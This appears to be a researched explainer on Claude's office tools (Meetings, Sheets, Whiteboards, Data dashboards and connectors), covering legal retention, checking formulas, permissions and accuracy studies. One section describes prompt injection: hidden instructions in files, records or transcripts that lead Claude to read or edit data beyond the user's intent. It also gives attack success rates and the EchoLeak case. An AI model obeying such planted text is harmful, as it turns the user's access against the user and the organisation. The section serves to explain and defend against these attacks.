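Until then, the host can ask aloud for consent once Claude has joined and everyone has arrived. If they all agree, their answers will be in the transcript. If someone objects, the host can remove Claude and delete what it has saved. In a state that requires all-party consent, asking before Claude joins would be safer still, since the transcript otherwise starts before anyone has answered.

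### Lawsuits and legal advice

A transcript can also cause trouble long after everyone has consented to it. In US federal lawsuits, each side can demand relevant electronic records from the other, including meeting transcripts. Ordinary minutes might note that a team discussed a product defect and decided to investigate. The transcript would also include an engineer's remark that "we've known about this for months", which may have been an exaggeration.

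A company can routinely delete old records, but once it expects a lawsuit it has to preserve the relevant ones, and a court can penalize it for losing them. An Enterprise customer with a 30-day retention period would then need to change the setting quickly, because Anthropic warns that it can't recover deleted data. Organizations can export content through Anthropic's Compliance API, which connects to monitoring and record-keeping software. Anthropic's *Visibility* recommends using the API as the record of what people and Claude wrote. OpenAI says its equivalent captures record-mode transcripts, but Anthropic's course material doesn't establish whether the Compliance API covers Meetings.

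Calls with lawyers need more care. In the US, a client can usually keep legal advice out of court, but only if the advice stays confidential. Using an outside company's software doesn't automatically end that protection, just as using email doesn't. The greater danger is probably that someone will share the meeting page with colleagues who don't need the advice. The other side could then argue that the company hadn't kept it confidential.

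Some organizations avoid the problem by keeping less. The University of North Carolina at Charlotte automatically deletes Zoom's AI summaries after 30 days and tells staff not to record meetings about sensitive personal or health information, according to the university's *What are the retention policies for AI Companion summaries and recordings?*. Digital Matters advised boards with a policy on minutes to decide how AI notes fit into it before anyone adds Claude to a board call. For a call with the company's lawyer, the safest choice is to leave Claude out and have a person take notes.

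## How Claude builds and edits spreadsheets and whiteboards

People can start a sheet or a board in an ordinary conversation with Claude, without a call. They still need to check the result. A reader can check a total in a spreadsheet by tracing it back to the numbers behind it. When Claude makes a whiteboard, it mostly sorts and rewords what people said, so only someone who knows what they meant can tell whether it is right.

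As with Meetings, most public descriptions repeat Anthropic's. Vonk wrote from the company's launch pages without trying the tools, and *Claude now has its own workplace tools* (Simons, 2026) summarizes Anthropic's announcement on X.

### From a prompt to a spreadsheet

A user asks for a spreadsheet in ordinary language, and Claude makes one as an artifact. According to Anthropic, a single prompt is often enough to make, for example, a campaign tracker or a hiring budget. The sheet can have several tabs, formulas, formatting and drop-downs, which are cases where people pick a cell's value from a fixed list. Both Claude and the team can then create and edit formulas (Anthropic, *Working with Claude Sheets, Whiteboards, and Interactive Connectors*, 2026).

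A short prompt like "make a hiring budget" doesn't specify the roles, the salaries or whether to include payroll taxes. Claude could ask for these details, look for the figures through a connector or make up plausible numbers. Making up numbers is the riskiest option, because an invented salary in a cell looks the same as a real one. Users can reduce this risk by supplying the figures themselves and asking Claude to leave unknown cells blank.

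### An illustration: a hiring budget

The budget below is an example with made-up figures, and Claude didn't produce it. A company plans to hire seven people next year and wants to know what they will cost that year.

| Row | A: Role | B: Hires | C: Annual salary | D: Start month | E: Months paid | F: Cost this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Engineer | 2 | $120,000 | 4 | 9 | $225,000 |
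| 3 | Designer | 1 | $96,000 | 7 | 6 | $60,000 |
| 4 | Recruiter | 1 | $72,000 | 1 | 12 | $90,000 |
| 5 | Support agent | 3 | $48,000 | 10 | 3 | $45,000 |
| 6 | Total | | | | | $420,000 |

Column D, the start month, has a drop-down with the numbers 1 to 12, which prevents entries like "spring". The only number on a second tab, called Assumptions, is the 25% in cell B1 that the company adds to salaries for payroll taxes and benefits.

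People type in columns A to D. Formulas produce the rest:

- E2 is `=13-D2`. Engineers who start in April, month 4, draw nine months' salary.
- F2 is `=B2*C2*E2/12*(1+Assumptions!B1)`. Two engineers cost $240,000 a year, nine months of that is $180,000, and the extra 25% makes $225,000.
- F6 is `=SUM(F2:F5)`, which adds up the four roles.

Rows 3 to 5 use the same formulas as row 2, with their own row numbers.

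Now someone asks Claude to "move the engineers' start to July". Claude should change one cell, and the formulas should change three more.

| Cell | Before | After | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2 | 4 | 7 | Claude typed a new month |
| E2 | 9 | 6 | The formula recalculated |
| F2 | $225,000 | $150,000 | The formula recalculated |
| F6 | $420,000 | $345,000 | The formula recalculated |

A reader can check this without repeating the whole calculation. One engineer costs $10,000 a month in salary, or $12,500 with the extra 25%. Two engineers for three fewer months should save $75,000, which is how much the total fell. The reader should also check that rows 3 to 5 haven't changed.

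### How Claude marks its edits

Anthropic says Claude can edit cells directly, "outlining each new edit so you can track changes". "Outlining" could mean drawing a border around a cell or describing the change in text. Vonk took it to mean that Claude highlights its edits in the cells, while Slashdot's digest says Claude explains them, and both may be right.

In the hiring budget, the edit is in D2, but the number that matters to the company is in F6. Anthropic doesn't specify in its launch post whether Claude also marks cells whose results change because of an edit elsewhere. If it doesn't, someone who looks only at the marked cells will see a 4 become a 7 and could miss a $75,000 drop in the total. Writing down the total before asking for a change would make the drop easier to catch.

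A mark on F2 or F6 would be a reason to look closer. Moving a start date shouldn't require editing those cells, so a mark would mean Claude had rewritten a formula or replaced it with a number.

The phrase "each new edit" may also mean that the marks from one request disappear when Claude carries out the next. A colleague who opens the sheet a day later might then not see what Claude had changed.

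### Why a live formula is easier to check than a typed total

If Claude had typed 420,000 into F6 instead of a formula, the sheet would look the same when the user opened it. After the engineers' start moved to July, F2 would fall to $150,000, but the total would stay at $420,000 until somebody noticed.

A reader can tell the two apart by clicking on the cell. If F6 contains `=SUM(F2:F5)`, they can see which rows it includes. They can also test it by setting the number of designers to 0, which should lower the total by $60,000, and then undoing the change. If the cell contains only 420000, they can check it only by adding up the column themselves. Even if the figures match, the total will be wrong as soon as somebody changes a salary.

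Vague requests make typed numbers more likely. Suppose a manager asks Claude to "cut the engineers' cost by a third". Claude could move their start date to July, which reduces the cost by exactly a third, or type 150,000 over the formula in F2. Either way, the total becomes $345,000.

In the second version, though, the row contradicts itself, because two engineers who start in April on $120,000 don't cost $150,000. The typed number also causes an error later. If the company raises its 25% assumption to 30%, the sheet with the July start gives the correct total of $358,800. The sheet with the typed number leaves the engineers' cost unchanged and gives $352,800, a $6,000 error that is easy to miss in a total that size.

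Formulas can be wrong too. If F6 were `=SUM(F2:F4)`, it would leave out the support agents, and the original total would be $375,000. People often make this mistake when they add a row at the bottom of a table. With a formula, though, anyone who clicks on the cell can see the mistake.

Formulas can't show whether the inputs are right. If engineers actually earn $135,000, the budget will be too low even if every calculation is correct. Someone has to check columns B to D and the 25% against the company's records, especially if Claude supplied any of those numbers.

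### Several people in one sheet

Users can share a sheet with their team and work on it together with Claude. Anthropic uses the phrase "in real time" for whiteboards but not for sheets, so it is unclear how quickly one person's edits to a sheet appear on another's screen.

Edits to different cells rarely conflict. If one person raises the engineers' salary to $126,000 while another moves their start date to July, F2 should reflect both changes and show $157,500. When two people type into the same cell, shared spreadsheets generally keep the value that arrives last.

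Claude makes such collisions more likely because a single request can cover a whole column and take a while. Suppose someone asks for a 3% raise on every salary. Claude reads the designer's salary as $96,000 and calculates $98,880. Meanwhile, a colleague corrects the salary to $100,000. If Claude then writes $98,880, it overwrites the correction, and the number looks reasonable enough that people may not question it. Anthropic's launch post doesn't explain how Sheets handles this. A team could avoid the problem by not editing a column while Claude is working on it.

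The post also doesn't cover how to restore an earlier version, how large a sheet can get or which formulas work. Vonk's warning about leaving edit history behind in Claude implies that Sheets keeps some history, but Vonk hadn't used it. Until a team has tried restoring an old version, exporting a copy before any large change is an easy precaution.

### Exporting a sheet

Users can export a sheet as .xlsx, Excel's own format, or as CSV. The choice matters more than it may appear to.

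An .xlsx file can hold tabs, formulas, formatting and drop-downs. Anthropic doesn't list which of these the export preserves, so a good first check in Excel is to click on the total and see whether the formula is still there.

CSV is plain text, with one line for each row and commas between the cells. A CSV export normally contains only one tab, with the results of formulas but not the formulas. After the move to July, the engineers' line would be `Engineer,2,120000,7,6,150000`. The total would be a typed number again, and the tab with the 25% assumption would be missing. CSV is fine for loading figures into accounting software but a poor choice for a colleague who needs to keep working on the budget.

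Users can also continue their work in Airtable, Asana, monday.com or Smartsheet. Asana and monday.com are mainly for managing projects, so they would suit the campaign tracker better than the hiring budget. The tracker is mostly a list of tasks with owners and due dates, which those programs can use directly, while the budget depends on its formulas.

An exported file is a separate copy. If the finance team corrects a salary in Excel, the sheet in Claude will still have the old figure, and people will need to agree on which file to treat as correct.

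### The limits of Sheets, and Claude for Excel

Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils Office Tools Ahead of IPO, Taking on Microsoft* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, says Sheets "closely resembles" Excel and Google Sheets. It probably resembles them more in appearance than in features, although Anthropic says it is working on adding more features.

Nicholas Lin, a product lead at Anthropic, described Sheets as fairly basic and not aimed at more complex work such as financial modeling. He said Anthropic's plug-ins for existing spreadsheet programs would work better for that. His remarks are taken from 凤凰网's *Anthropic将发布办公套件整合AI功能 对抗微软、谷歌* (2026), a Chinese account of the Bloomberg report, so his English wording may have differed slightly.

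A financial model is harder than a hiring budget because far more cells depend on each other. One of Anthropic's sample requests for Claude for Excel is a "three-statement model", which links a company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement. Delaying two engineers, which changed three results in the hiring budget, would also change profit, tax and cash for every later period in a three-statement model. Some of these models are circular, because interest depends on how much the company borrows, and borrowing depends on how much cash is left after interest.

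Users install the Claude for Excel add-in from Microsoft's marketplace and use it on ordinary workbooks. Anthropic lists support for Excel on the web, on Macs and, with a Microsoft 365 subscription, on Windows. The add-in can import figures from financial data providers such as S&P Global and LSEG.

Anthropic describes Claude's edits in Excel in more detail than its edits in Sheets. In Excel, Claude highlights every cell it updates and adds a comment explaining the change, according to Anthropic's help page. When it explains a calculation, it links to the cells involved. Users can also ask it to trace errors such as `#REF!`, which usually means that a formula points to a deleted cell.

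| | Claude Sheets | Claude for Excel |
|---|---|---|
| Where the work is | An artifact in Claude | An Excel workbook |
| Features Anthropic names | Tabs, formulas, formatting, drop-downs | Also pivot tables, charts, conditional formatting, sorting and filtering |
| How Claude marks edits | Outlines each new edit | Highlights cells and adds comments |
| Saving Claude's changes | No approval step in the launch post | Only after the user agrees |
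| More suitable for | Trackers and simple budgets | Financial models and existing workbooks |

The entry on saving comes from Anthropic's product page *Claude for Microsoft 365*. An approval step is most valuable in a workbook that other people already rely on, because a bad edit could reach a board report before anyone reviews it.

Spreadsheets from outside sources can also hide text in cells, formulas or comments that Claude mistakes for instructions (prompt injection), so Anthropic tells users to open only trusted spreadsheets with Claude for Excel. A salary survey from an unfamiliar recruiter, for example, could contain such text and still look normal. The same care would be sensible before pasting that survey into Claude Sheets, since Claude reads the contents there too.

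Sheets is probably enough for a new hiring budget with seven people. If the company already keeps its budget in a workbook that links to other files, moving it to Sheets would be a mistake, and Claude for Excel is the better option.

Claude Sheets is easy to confuse with two other Anthropic products, but it is the only one of the three with its own spreadsheet. Claude for Sheets is an older extension for Google Sheets that lets people send requests to Claude from cells, and users need an API key to set it up, according to Anthropic's *Google Sheets add-on*. Claude for Google Workspace, an add-on that edits Google files, has been in beta since October 2026, when Anthropic announced it in *Claude now works with Google Docs, Sheets, and Slides* (2026).

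### From a spoken plan to a board

With Whiteboards, users can talk through a "messy plan" aloud, and Claude can turn it into a board with a timeline, owners and dates. The team can then edit the board together.

For each task, Claude has to find in the conversation what needs doing, who will do it and when. People rarely state all three in one sentence. Suppose a team planning a product launch says that Dana will finish the press release by March 5, that Luis will send it out a week later, and that somebody has to update the website before then.

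| Task | Owner | Date | What Claude has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the press release | Dana | March 5 | Nothing, because the team gave every detail |
| Send out the press release | Luis | March 12 | "A week later" means seven days after March 5 |
| Update the website | Nobody yet | Before March 5 or March 12 | What "then" refers to, and that no one has volunteered |

If Claude completes the third row by putting the website under Luis, who spoke last, the team may leave thinking that someone has agreed to do it. A blank space would be more useful because it would prompt somebody to ask who will. Users can ask Claude to leave gaps visible, and the people named on the board should read it before the conversation ends.

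Like a typed total, a date on a board may not update when something it depends on changes. Luis's date depends on Dana's, but the board may show only "March 12". If Dana's press release slips to March 10, Luis's date should move to March 17. Anthropic's launch post doesn't describe any link between dates, so someone would probably have to change Luis's date by hand or ask Claude to do it. In a spreadsheet, a formula that adds seven days to Dana's date would update Luis's automatically. A plan with many such dependencies probably belongs in a sheet once the team has settled on the tasks.

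### Sorting a team's notes

Claude can also start with notes that people write themselves. Anthropic's example is a retrospective, a meeting where a team reviews a project and discusses what to do differently. Everyone adds notes to the board, then Claude groups them by theme and drafts action items for each person.

Grouping notes by hand is tedious, so this could save real time. But the groups affect what the team decides to do. Imagine that four of the notes are:

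- "Friday releases kept breaking."
- "Nobody on call knew how to undo a release."
- "We shipped too late in the week."
- "New people got no training."

Claude could put the first three under "releases" and draft an action item to stop releasing on Fridays. Or it could put the second and fourth under "training" and ask someone to write instructions for undoing a release. Both are reasonable, but stopping Friday releases wouldn't help the team recover when a release breaks on a Tuesday.

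A whiteboard has no formulas to click on, so the team has to check it by reading it. They can count the notes before and after to make sure none have disappeared. They should also look at any theme with a single note, since one person may have noticed a serious problem that everyone else missed. The people named in action items need to agree to them, because Claude can draft a task for someone who has no time to do it.

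A user can ask Claude about one part of a board by dragging a box around it. This helps because items on a board have no addresses like F6 in a spreadsheet, and descriptions such as "the notes near the top left" are clumsy. With a box around the release notes, for example, a user could ask which of the problems the team could fix before the next launch. Something outside the box, such as the note about training, might also matter, so the user should check before acting on the answer.

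### Turning a board into something else

When the brainstorming is over, Claude can turn the board into a document or a slide deck. To do this, it has to decide what to leave out and what to put first. Ideas that sat side by side on the board have to appear in some order in a document, and readers often assume that the first is the most important. A team that hasn't agreed on its priorities should settle them before asking for the document, or at least tell Claude not to imply a ranking.

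Users can instead take the board to another whiteboard tool, such as Lucid, Miro or Vani by Zoho, and continue there with their team. Anthropic doesn't mention later changes coming back to Claude, so the team could end up with two versions, as with an exported budget.

Anthropic says that Claude keeps the context as an idea moves from a whiteboard to a spreadsheet to a dashboard, so people don't have to repeat the details. A company could sketch its hiring plan on a board and then ask Claude for the budget. Someone should still compare the start dates on the board with column D of the budget spreadsheet, since a misread month would change the cost without causing a visible error. To make the dashboard, the company would also have to connect a system such as a data warehouse or customer database, which Claude Data always requires, according to Vonk.

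## How Claude reaches company data and other apps

When someone on a call asks what last year's event cost, the answer may be in an accounting database, a Google Drive file or an old email. Two other November 10 releases help Claude find it. Claude Data helps it reach a company's databases, and interactive connectors help it reach applications made by other companies.

### Asking a database a question

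Many companies keep their sales, payments and customer records in a data warehouse, a large database for analysis. To get a figure out of it, someone has to write a query, usually in a language called SQL. People who don't know SQL have to ask the data team and wait for an answer.

With Claude Data, users ask questions about their data in ordinary language. Claude queries the database, puts the results on a dashboard and keeps it current as the data changes. Users can click any number to see the query behind it, and each chart shows when its data was last refreshed, according to Anthropic's *Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude* (2026). Many of the people who need Claude Data can't read SQL, so seeing the query is of limited help to them. They can ask Claude to explain it, but then they are relying on Claude to check its own work.

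Anthropic recommends dashboards for quick questions, such as how this week's signups compare with last month's. For deeper analysis, users can send a dashboard to a specialized program such as Amplitude, Hex or Sigma.

Anthropic uses Claude for 95% of its own business analytics queries and puts the accuracy at about 95%. That is good for a single question, but a dashboard of ten charts would be entirely right only about 60% of the time, if each chart had a 95% chance of being right and the errors were independent. A company with messier data could get less accurate answers. Anthropic warns that simply connecting Claude to a data warehouse "can create a false sense of precision", because people lose touch with the experts who used to steer them to the right data.

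### One definition of "active customer"

Sometimes a query runs correctly but answers a slightly different question from the one the user meant. For example, a software company might want to know how many active customers it has. Marketing counts everyone who logged in during the last 30 days, while finance counts everyone who paid in that period.

| Customers | Number | Marketing counts them | Finance counts them |
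|---|---|---|---|
| Paid and logged in | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Paid but didn't log in | 1,500 | No | Yes |
| Logged in on a free trial | 2,400 | Yes | No |
| Neither | 3,100 | No | No |
| Total active | | 8,400 | 7,500 |

The departments disagree about 3,900 customers, but their totals differ by only 900, which people might attribute to timing. If a promotion brings in another 1,000 people on free trials, marketing will report 12% growth and finance will report none.

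Certified queries are meant to prevent this:

1. The data team agrees on a definition with the departments. Suppose it chooses finance's.
2. It writes and tests a query for that definition. In SQL this could be `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM payments WHERE paid_on >= CURRENT_DATE - 30`, which counts each customer with a recent payment once.
3. It certifies the query as the one everyone should use.
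4. Someone in marketing asks Claude for a chart of active customers. If Claude builds the chart on the certified query, the chart carries a "certified" badge.
5. Finance makes its own chart from the same query. Both departments now report 7,500.

Step 1 is the hard part, and Claude can't do it for them. Marketing's number is better for judging how many people use the product and finance's for forecasting revenue, so the company may be better off certifying both under different names, such as "monthly users" and "paying customers".

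A badge certifies the definition but not the records behind it. If the payments table is missing a week of data, the certified total will be wrong in every department. A chart without a badge may still use marketing's old definition, so anyone comparing two charts should check that both have the badge.

### Written stories, narrated videos and shared results

Claude Data can also draft a written account of the figures, or a short narrated video, for the user to review. This adds claims that no query can confirm. Claude might write that active customers fell "because of the price increase" when the data shows only that both happened in the same month. Vonk argued that a confident voice explaining a wrong number is more persuasive than the same number in a spreadsheet. Whoever shares the video should check its claims about causes as well as its figures.

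Live sharing lets colleagues see a dashboard's results without access to the database, which is convenient for a sales team that only needs totals. But summary figures can reveal individual records. A chart of average pay by job title, for example, shows the exact salary of anyone who is the only person with that title. As Vonk pointed out, the warehouse's permissions are no longer the only control on who sees the data, so the person sharing has to think about who should see the results.

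### How a connector works

Connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced for linking AI models to other software. An application's developer can build one connector for any AI program that supports MCP, so AI companies don't each have to write separate code for every application.

A connector gives Claude a list of tools, each for one kind of task. Anthropic's directory page *Microsoft 365* lists seven tools for the connector to Microsoft's office software. They search SharePoint files, SharePoint folders, Outlook email, Outlook calendars and Teams chats, find times when people are free to meet, and open a particular item.

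Suppose a user has connected their work account and asks, "When did the venue confirm our booking?" Claude picks the email search and sends search terms to the connector, which runs the search under the user's account and returns the matches. Claude then opens the most promising email and answers from it. If the first search finds nothing, Claude can try different search terms.

Claude can't send emails or delete files through this connector because none of its seven tools does either. Other connectors allow more, such as Slack's, which can send messages.

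Forlini's figure of over 9,000 connected apps is probably too high, because Anthropic's count includes plugins as well as connectors, some of them built by community members. Plugins can add ready-made skills for particular jobs. The Workday plugin, for instance, helps HR teams with time off and expenses.

### Applications that open inside Claude

An ordinary connector returns information for Claude to describe, while an interactive connector can show the application itself, as a small card in the conversation, in a panel beside it or full screen. A user who asks about a project's status might see the team's Asana board. They can tick off a task there, or ask Claude to do it and watch the change appear.

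The cards work for all users, including on phones. According to Anthropic's *Use interactive connectors in Claude*, only the side panel and full-site views require the merged version of chat and Cowork. Team customers who did not yet have that version in November could still use the cards.

The launch partners included Asana, Canva, Dropbox, monday.com and Smartsheet, according to KIberblick's *Claude arbeitet jetzt direkt in Asana und Canva* (2026). Users get the full editor for Notion and Atlassian's Confluence, and sign in to their own account. These views rely on MCP Apps, an open extension of MCP, so a partner's app can also run in other AI programs that support the extension. Some partners compete with Claude's new tools, which gives them a reason to build for Claude without depending on it entirely.

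Anthropic runs the in-chat views in a sandbox, separate from the rest of the page, and developers have to declare in advance which outside websites a view needs. Users can't buy anything through these views. KIberblick found no explanation of how much of the conversation an embedded app can see, or how long the data it displays is stored. A company should ask the partner about both before opening the app beside a confidential discussion.

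### What Claude may read and change

Several people decide how far a connector can go.

| Limit | Who sets it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Available tools | The connector's developer | Claude can take only the actions the developer has built |
| Account permissions | Whoever manages the application | Claude can open only what the user's account can |
| Connector settings | An owner of the Claude organization | Claude can, for example, read Slack but not send messages |
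| Approval | The user | Claude asks before making a change, unless the user has permanently allowed that action |

Interactive connectors use the permissions the user granted when connecting the application, so the upgrade adds no new ones. But organizations that had allowed all of a connector's tools get its new functions automatically. KIberblick advised admins to review those settings and to be as strict about Claude's write access as they would be about a new colleague's during probation. That seems right, especially where people have permanently allowed an action, because Claude can then rewrite a project plan or a customer record without asking.

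Admins can also connect some applications for the whole organization, so that employees don't have to do it themselves. In one version, still in beta, every role gets access by default, so an admin who wants only the sales team to use a connector has to change the default.

Enterprise admins can review activity in audit logs and set spending limits, EconoTimes reported. If their company labels sensitive files with Microsoft Purview, admins can also choose labels that Claude shouldn't read, but the blocking works only "on a best-effort basis", according to Anthropic's *Block files and email by sensitivity label, now generally available*. A file that would cause serious harm if it leaked should therefore be kept where the user's connected account can't open it.

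### Why a file can carry an instruction

These limits depend on Claude doing what the user wants, which prompt injection can prevent. The user's request and the material to be read both reach a language model as text, and the model has no completely reliable way to tell which parts are instructions. If a document contains a sentence addressed to an AI, Claude should treat it as part of the document, but a model sometimes obeys it instead.

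The office tools give Claude text from many people. A supplier may have written a shared file, and a stranger may have filled in the web form that created a customer record. A guest's remark on a call becomes part of the transcript, which Claude may read again weeks later when a colleague asks what the meeting decided. Keeping Claude out of calls with guests keeps their remarks out of its transcripts, but Claude can still read text from suppliers and strangers in files and records.

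An instruction in a supplier's file could lead Claude to search records that the supplier can't open. Existing permissions don't stop this kind of attack, because Claude acts with the user's access. The user may never see the text that misled Claude.

Office software has already had this problem. In June 2025, security researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A single email could have made Copilot leak company data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

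### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic publishes test results in system cards, the long documents that accompany its models. VentureBeat reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, and later those for Opus 4.8 from May.

| Model | What Claude was operating | Attempts | Added safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | A graphical interface | 1 | No | 17.8% |
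| Opus 4.6 | A graphical interface | 200 | No | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | A graphical interface | 200 | Yes | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | A web browser | 1 | No | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | A web browser | 1 | Yes | 0.5% |

The table shows that attackers are more likely to succeed if they keep trying, and that safeguards around a model can matter more than the model's own resistance. It doesn't show that one model was safer than the other, because the two faced different tests. The setting also matters, since Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without any added safeguards.

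Opus 5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced on July 24 as an upgrade to Opus 4.8, did much better. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be around 2%, and real attackers look for weaknesses the tests missed. In a broader test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2%, according to TechFeed. If that rate held in offices, about two of every 1,000 malicious files would work.

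The broader test is partly independent, because Anthropic developed it with the security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. Anthropic also has outsiders attack its models and runs a live bug bounty, which rewards people for finding weaknesses. But there seems to be no independent test of Claude in a shared spreadsheet, on a whiteboard or in a video call, so the rates for the new office tools are unknown.

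Comparing Claude with ChatGPT is also difficult. VentureBeat noted that the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 covered only connectors, and only attacks OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Anthropic has released several models since July, and Opus 5's prompt injection results may not apply to them, so a company should check the system card for the model it uses. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for the newest, which has a section on prompt injection.

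### When Claude is fooled anyway

Suppose a salesperson asks Claude to summarize a customer record, and the record contains an instruction that Claude follows. The salesperson's connectors let Claude read and edit customer records but only read Slack.

Claude can't post in Slack because an admin has turned that tool off. It can't open payroll files because the salesperson doesn't have access to them. If it tries to edit another customer's record, the salesperson gets an approval request and may question why a summary requires that edit. The audit log may later help the company work out what happened.

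If the salesperson has permanently allowed edits, no approval request appears. Approval also doesn't prevent errors in the summary. Claude could leave out a customer's unpaid bills, or include details from another account that the salesperson then forwards without noticing. Claude has the permissions it needs in both cases, so only a careful reader would catch the error.

Some protections don't depend on Claude's judgment. Anthropic says that when Claude Tag, the version of Claude in Slack, queries Google's BigQuery, the model never receives the database key, and Google refuses requests to create or delete tables. Even if Claude were tricked, it couldn't delete the company's sales history through this connection. It could still read anything the connected account can read, so that account should have access only to the data people need to ask about.

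Companies can apply the same idea to other connectors by turning off the tools that write data if nobody uses them and keeping approval on for the rest. Users can also open a stranger's file in a conversation where the connectors to sensitive data are off. This is somewhat less convenient, but tasks such as summarizing a supplier's brochure rarely require the customer database.

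## How good AI is at notes, spreadsheets and office work

Anthropic gave no figures for accuracy or time saved when it announced Sheets and Whiteboards, and its post on Meetings has none either. By early December 2026, nobody else seemed to have published a test of the three tools. The closest figure is the roughly 95% accuracy that Anthropic reports for its own analytics queries, but those are questions to a database.

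The next best evidence comes from other meeting assistants, other spreadsheet tools and tests of the models themselves. It helps show which mistakes to look for, but it is a poor guide to how often Claude will make them. Whiteboards have the least evidence of the three, probably because there are several reasonable ways to group a team's notes into themes, so the result is hard to score.

### Mistakes in meeting notes

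Speech recognition software may transcribe a word incorrectly or attribute it to the wrong person. The language model that writes the summary may also misinterpret a correct transcript.

Researchers usually score transcripts by word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, missed or added, divided by the number people said. Stricter versions also count a word as wrong if the software credits it to the wrong speaker. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that the best systems in a competition to transcribe office meetings had an error rate of about 11% by one of these stricter measures. The microphones were some distance from the speakers, which makes transcription harder than on most Google Meet calls, where people usually have their own microphone.

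Bad transcripts did surprisingly little harm to the summaries. When Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash summarized the same meetings, its summaries of some transcripts with error rates above 50% were about as good as those of the best transcripts. A language model can often infer a garbled word from the sentences around it.

AI note-taking works less well for names. *OSynth* (2026), a test using synthetic meetings, gives an example in which Yuki says "Already doing it" and the transcript credits the remark to an unknown speaker. In the same test, mistakes with names in the transcript caused action items to be assigned to the wrong person. A summary can therefore score well by getting the topics and decisions right, yet still assign Yuki's task to someone else.

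*Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) describes the mistakes meeting assistants make when interpreting a transcript. The table shows six of them in a made-up call about a customer event.

| Mistake | What people said | What the notes might claim |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong speaker | Priya objected to the date | Tom objected to the date |
| Overstated decision | "The harbor venue could work" | The team chose the harbor venue |
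| Invented action item | "Someone should call the caterer" | Tom will call the caterer by Friday |
| Unsupported number | Two problems with the schedule | "All three problems" with the schedule |
| Wrong reason | Priya found the venue ugly | Priya found the venue too expensive |
| Overconfident paraphrase | "This is too much" | The budget is too high |

The overstated decision is probably the most harmful error, because people consult notes to avoid arguing about the same thing twice. Someone who missed the call could sign a contract with the harbor venue, relying on the notes.

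It is harder to find out how common these mistakes are. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (2026) compared summaries with reference notes and counted 5,619 unsupported claims in 678 evaluations (about eight each) and 2,200 missing points in 680 evaluations (about three each). But 78% of the unsupported claims came from White House material, which isn't much like a weekly team call. In the rest of the material, the counts were nearly even, at 1,240 unsupported claims and 1,094 missing points.

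Some claims marked "unsupported" may also be true but missing from the reference notes, so eight errors per summary is probably an overestimate, even for the meetings in that study.

Points missing from meeting notes deserve more attention than they usually get. A participant who reads an invented commitment may well object to it, but nothing in the notes reminds them of a concern that Claude left out. People who raised something important on a call should check that the notes include it.

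Corrections are easier while everyone is still present. The system in *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) summarizes what each speaker has said in one sentence, so that people can point out mistakes during the meeting. It reduced confusion between speakers by 44% in simulations, although a language model made the corrections instead of people. A team using Claude Meetings could do something similar by having someone read out the action items before the call ends.

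### Taking part in a live meeting

An assistant that takes part in a call also has to contribute at the right moments. Recent tests suggest that AI is much worse at this than at understanding what people said.

*MP-Bench* (2026) tested voice agents in group conversations. Models that worked from recordings understood the conversations well, but did little better than chance when they had to take part. Models designed to respond in real time did poorly at both. Explicit instructions about how to behave in a group didn't solve the problem.

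Real meetings could be even harder, because the test had no background noise or overlapping speech. In AMI, a widely used collection of recorded meetings, people talk over each other 24.5% of the time.

*Speak for Me* (2026) describes a system that decides when to speak on a meeting participant's behalf. The researchers replayed 10 recorded research meetings and had the system take a participant's place in 42 runs.

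| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions about whether to speak | 73.5% | 67.4% to 81.3% |
| Decisions to speak that were right | 74.9% | 63.2% to 86.6% |
| Moments to speak that the system caught | 61.1% | 50.4% to 73.3% |

The last row is the most informative. Each person in a six-person meeting is silent most of the time, so a system can make many correct decisions just by keeping quiet. This system missed nearly four in ten of the moments when it should have spoken. Its main version ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a current model might do better.

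People don't always agree on when an AI assistant should interrupt a conversation. In *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), 89 participants held typed conversations in groups of two to four, then wrote factual messages that could have helped. Everyone in the group judged when, if ever, each message should have appeared, for a total of 1,091 judgments. When participants reconsidered their choices after seeing the others', they kept their original choice 85% of the time. Discussing a disagreement about timing may therefore not help much.

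A meeting assistant could ask before speaking. *Jarvis* (2026) tested a speaking agent in live Zoom meetings about a research paper. The lead participant deliberately made false statements, for example that a user base was "about 10 times" larger when the paper gave 200 times. At first, the agent spoke whenever it had something to say. In the second part of the study, it raised a Zoom hand and dropped the point if nobody invited it to speak within 60 seconds. Every group tried the two versions in the same order, so their ratings don't reliably show which was better.

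Claude Meetings avoids most of this difficulty because Claude mainly waits for a request and answers in the chat. Claude still has to notice that someone is talking to it, but that is easier than deciding unprompted to correct a colleague's figure. The poor results on MP-Bench would matter more if Anthropic later had Claude volunteer comments aloud.

### What a spreadsheet test asks for

SpreadsheetBench, which Ma and colleagues released in 2024, has 912 questions that people asked on Excel forums. Each task has a workbook and a request, such as copying every overdue invoice to a second tab. The AI edits the workbook, and a program compares the relevant cells with the correct answer.

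Most tasks come with several versions of the workbook, each with different data. A solution has to work on all of them, so an AI that types in a total instead of a formula will usually fail.

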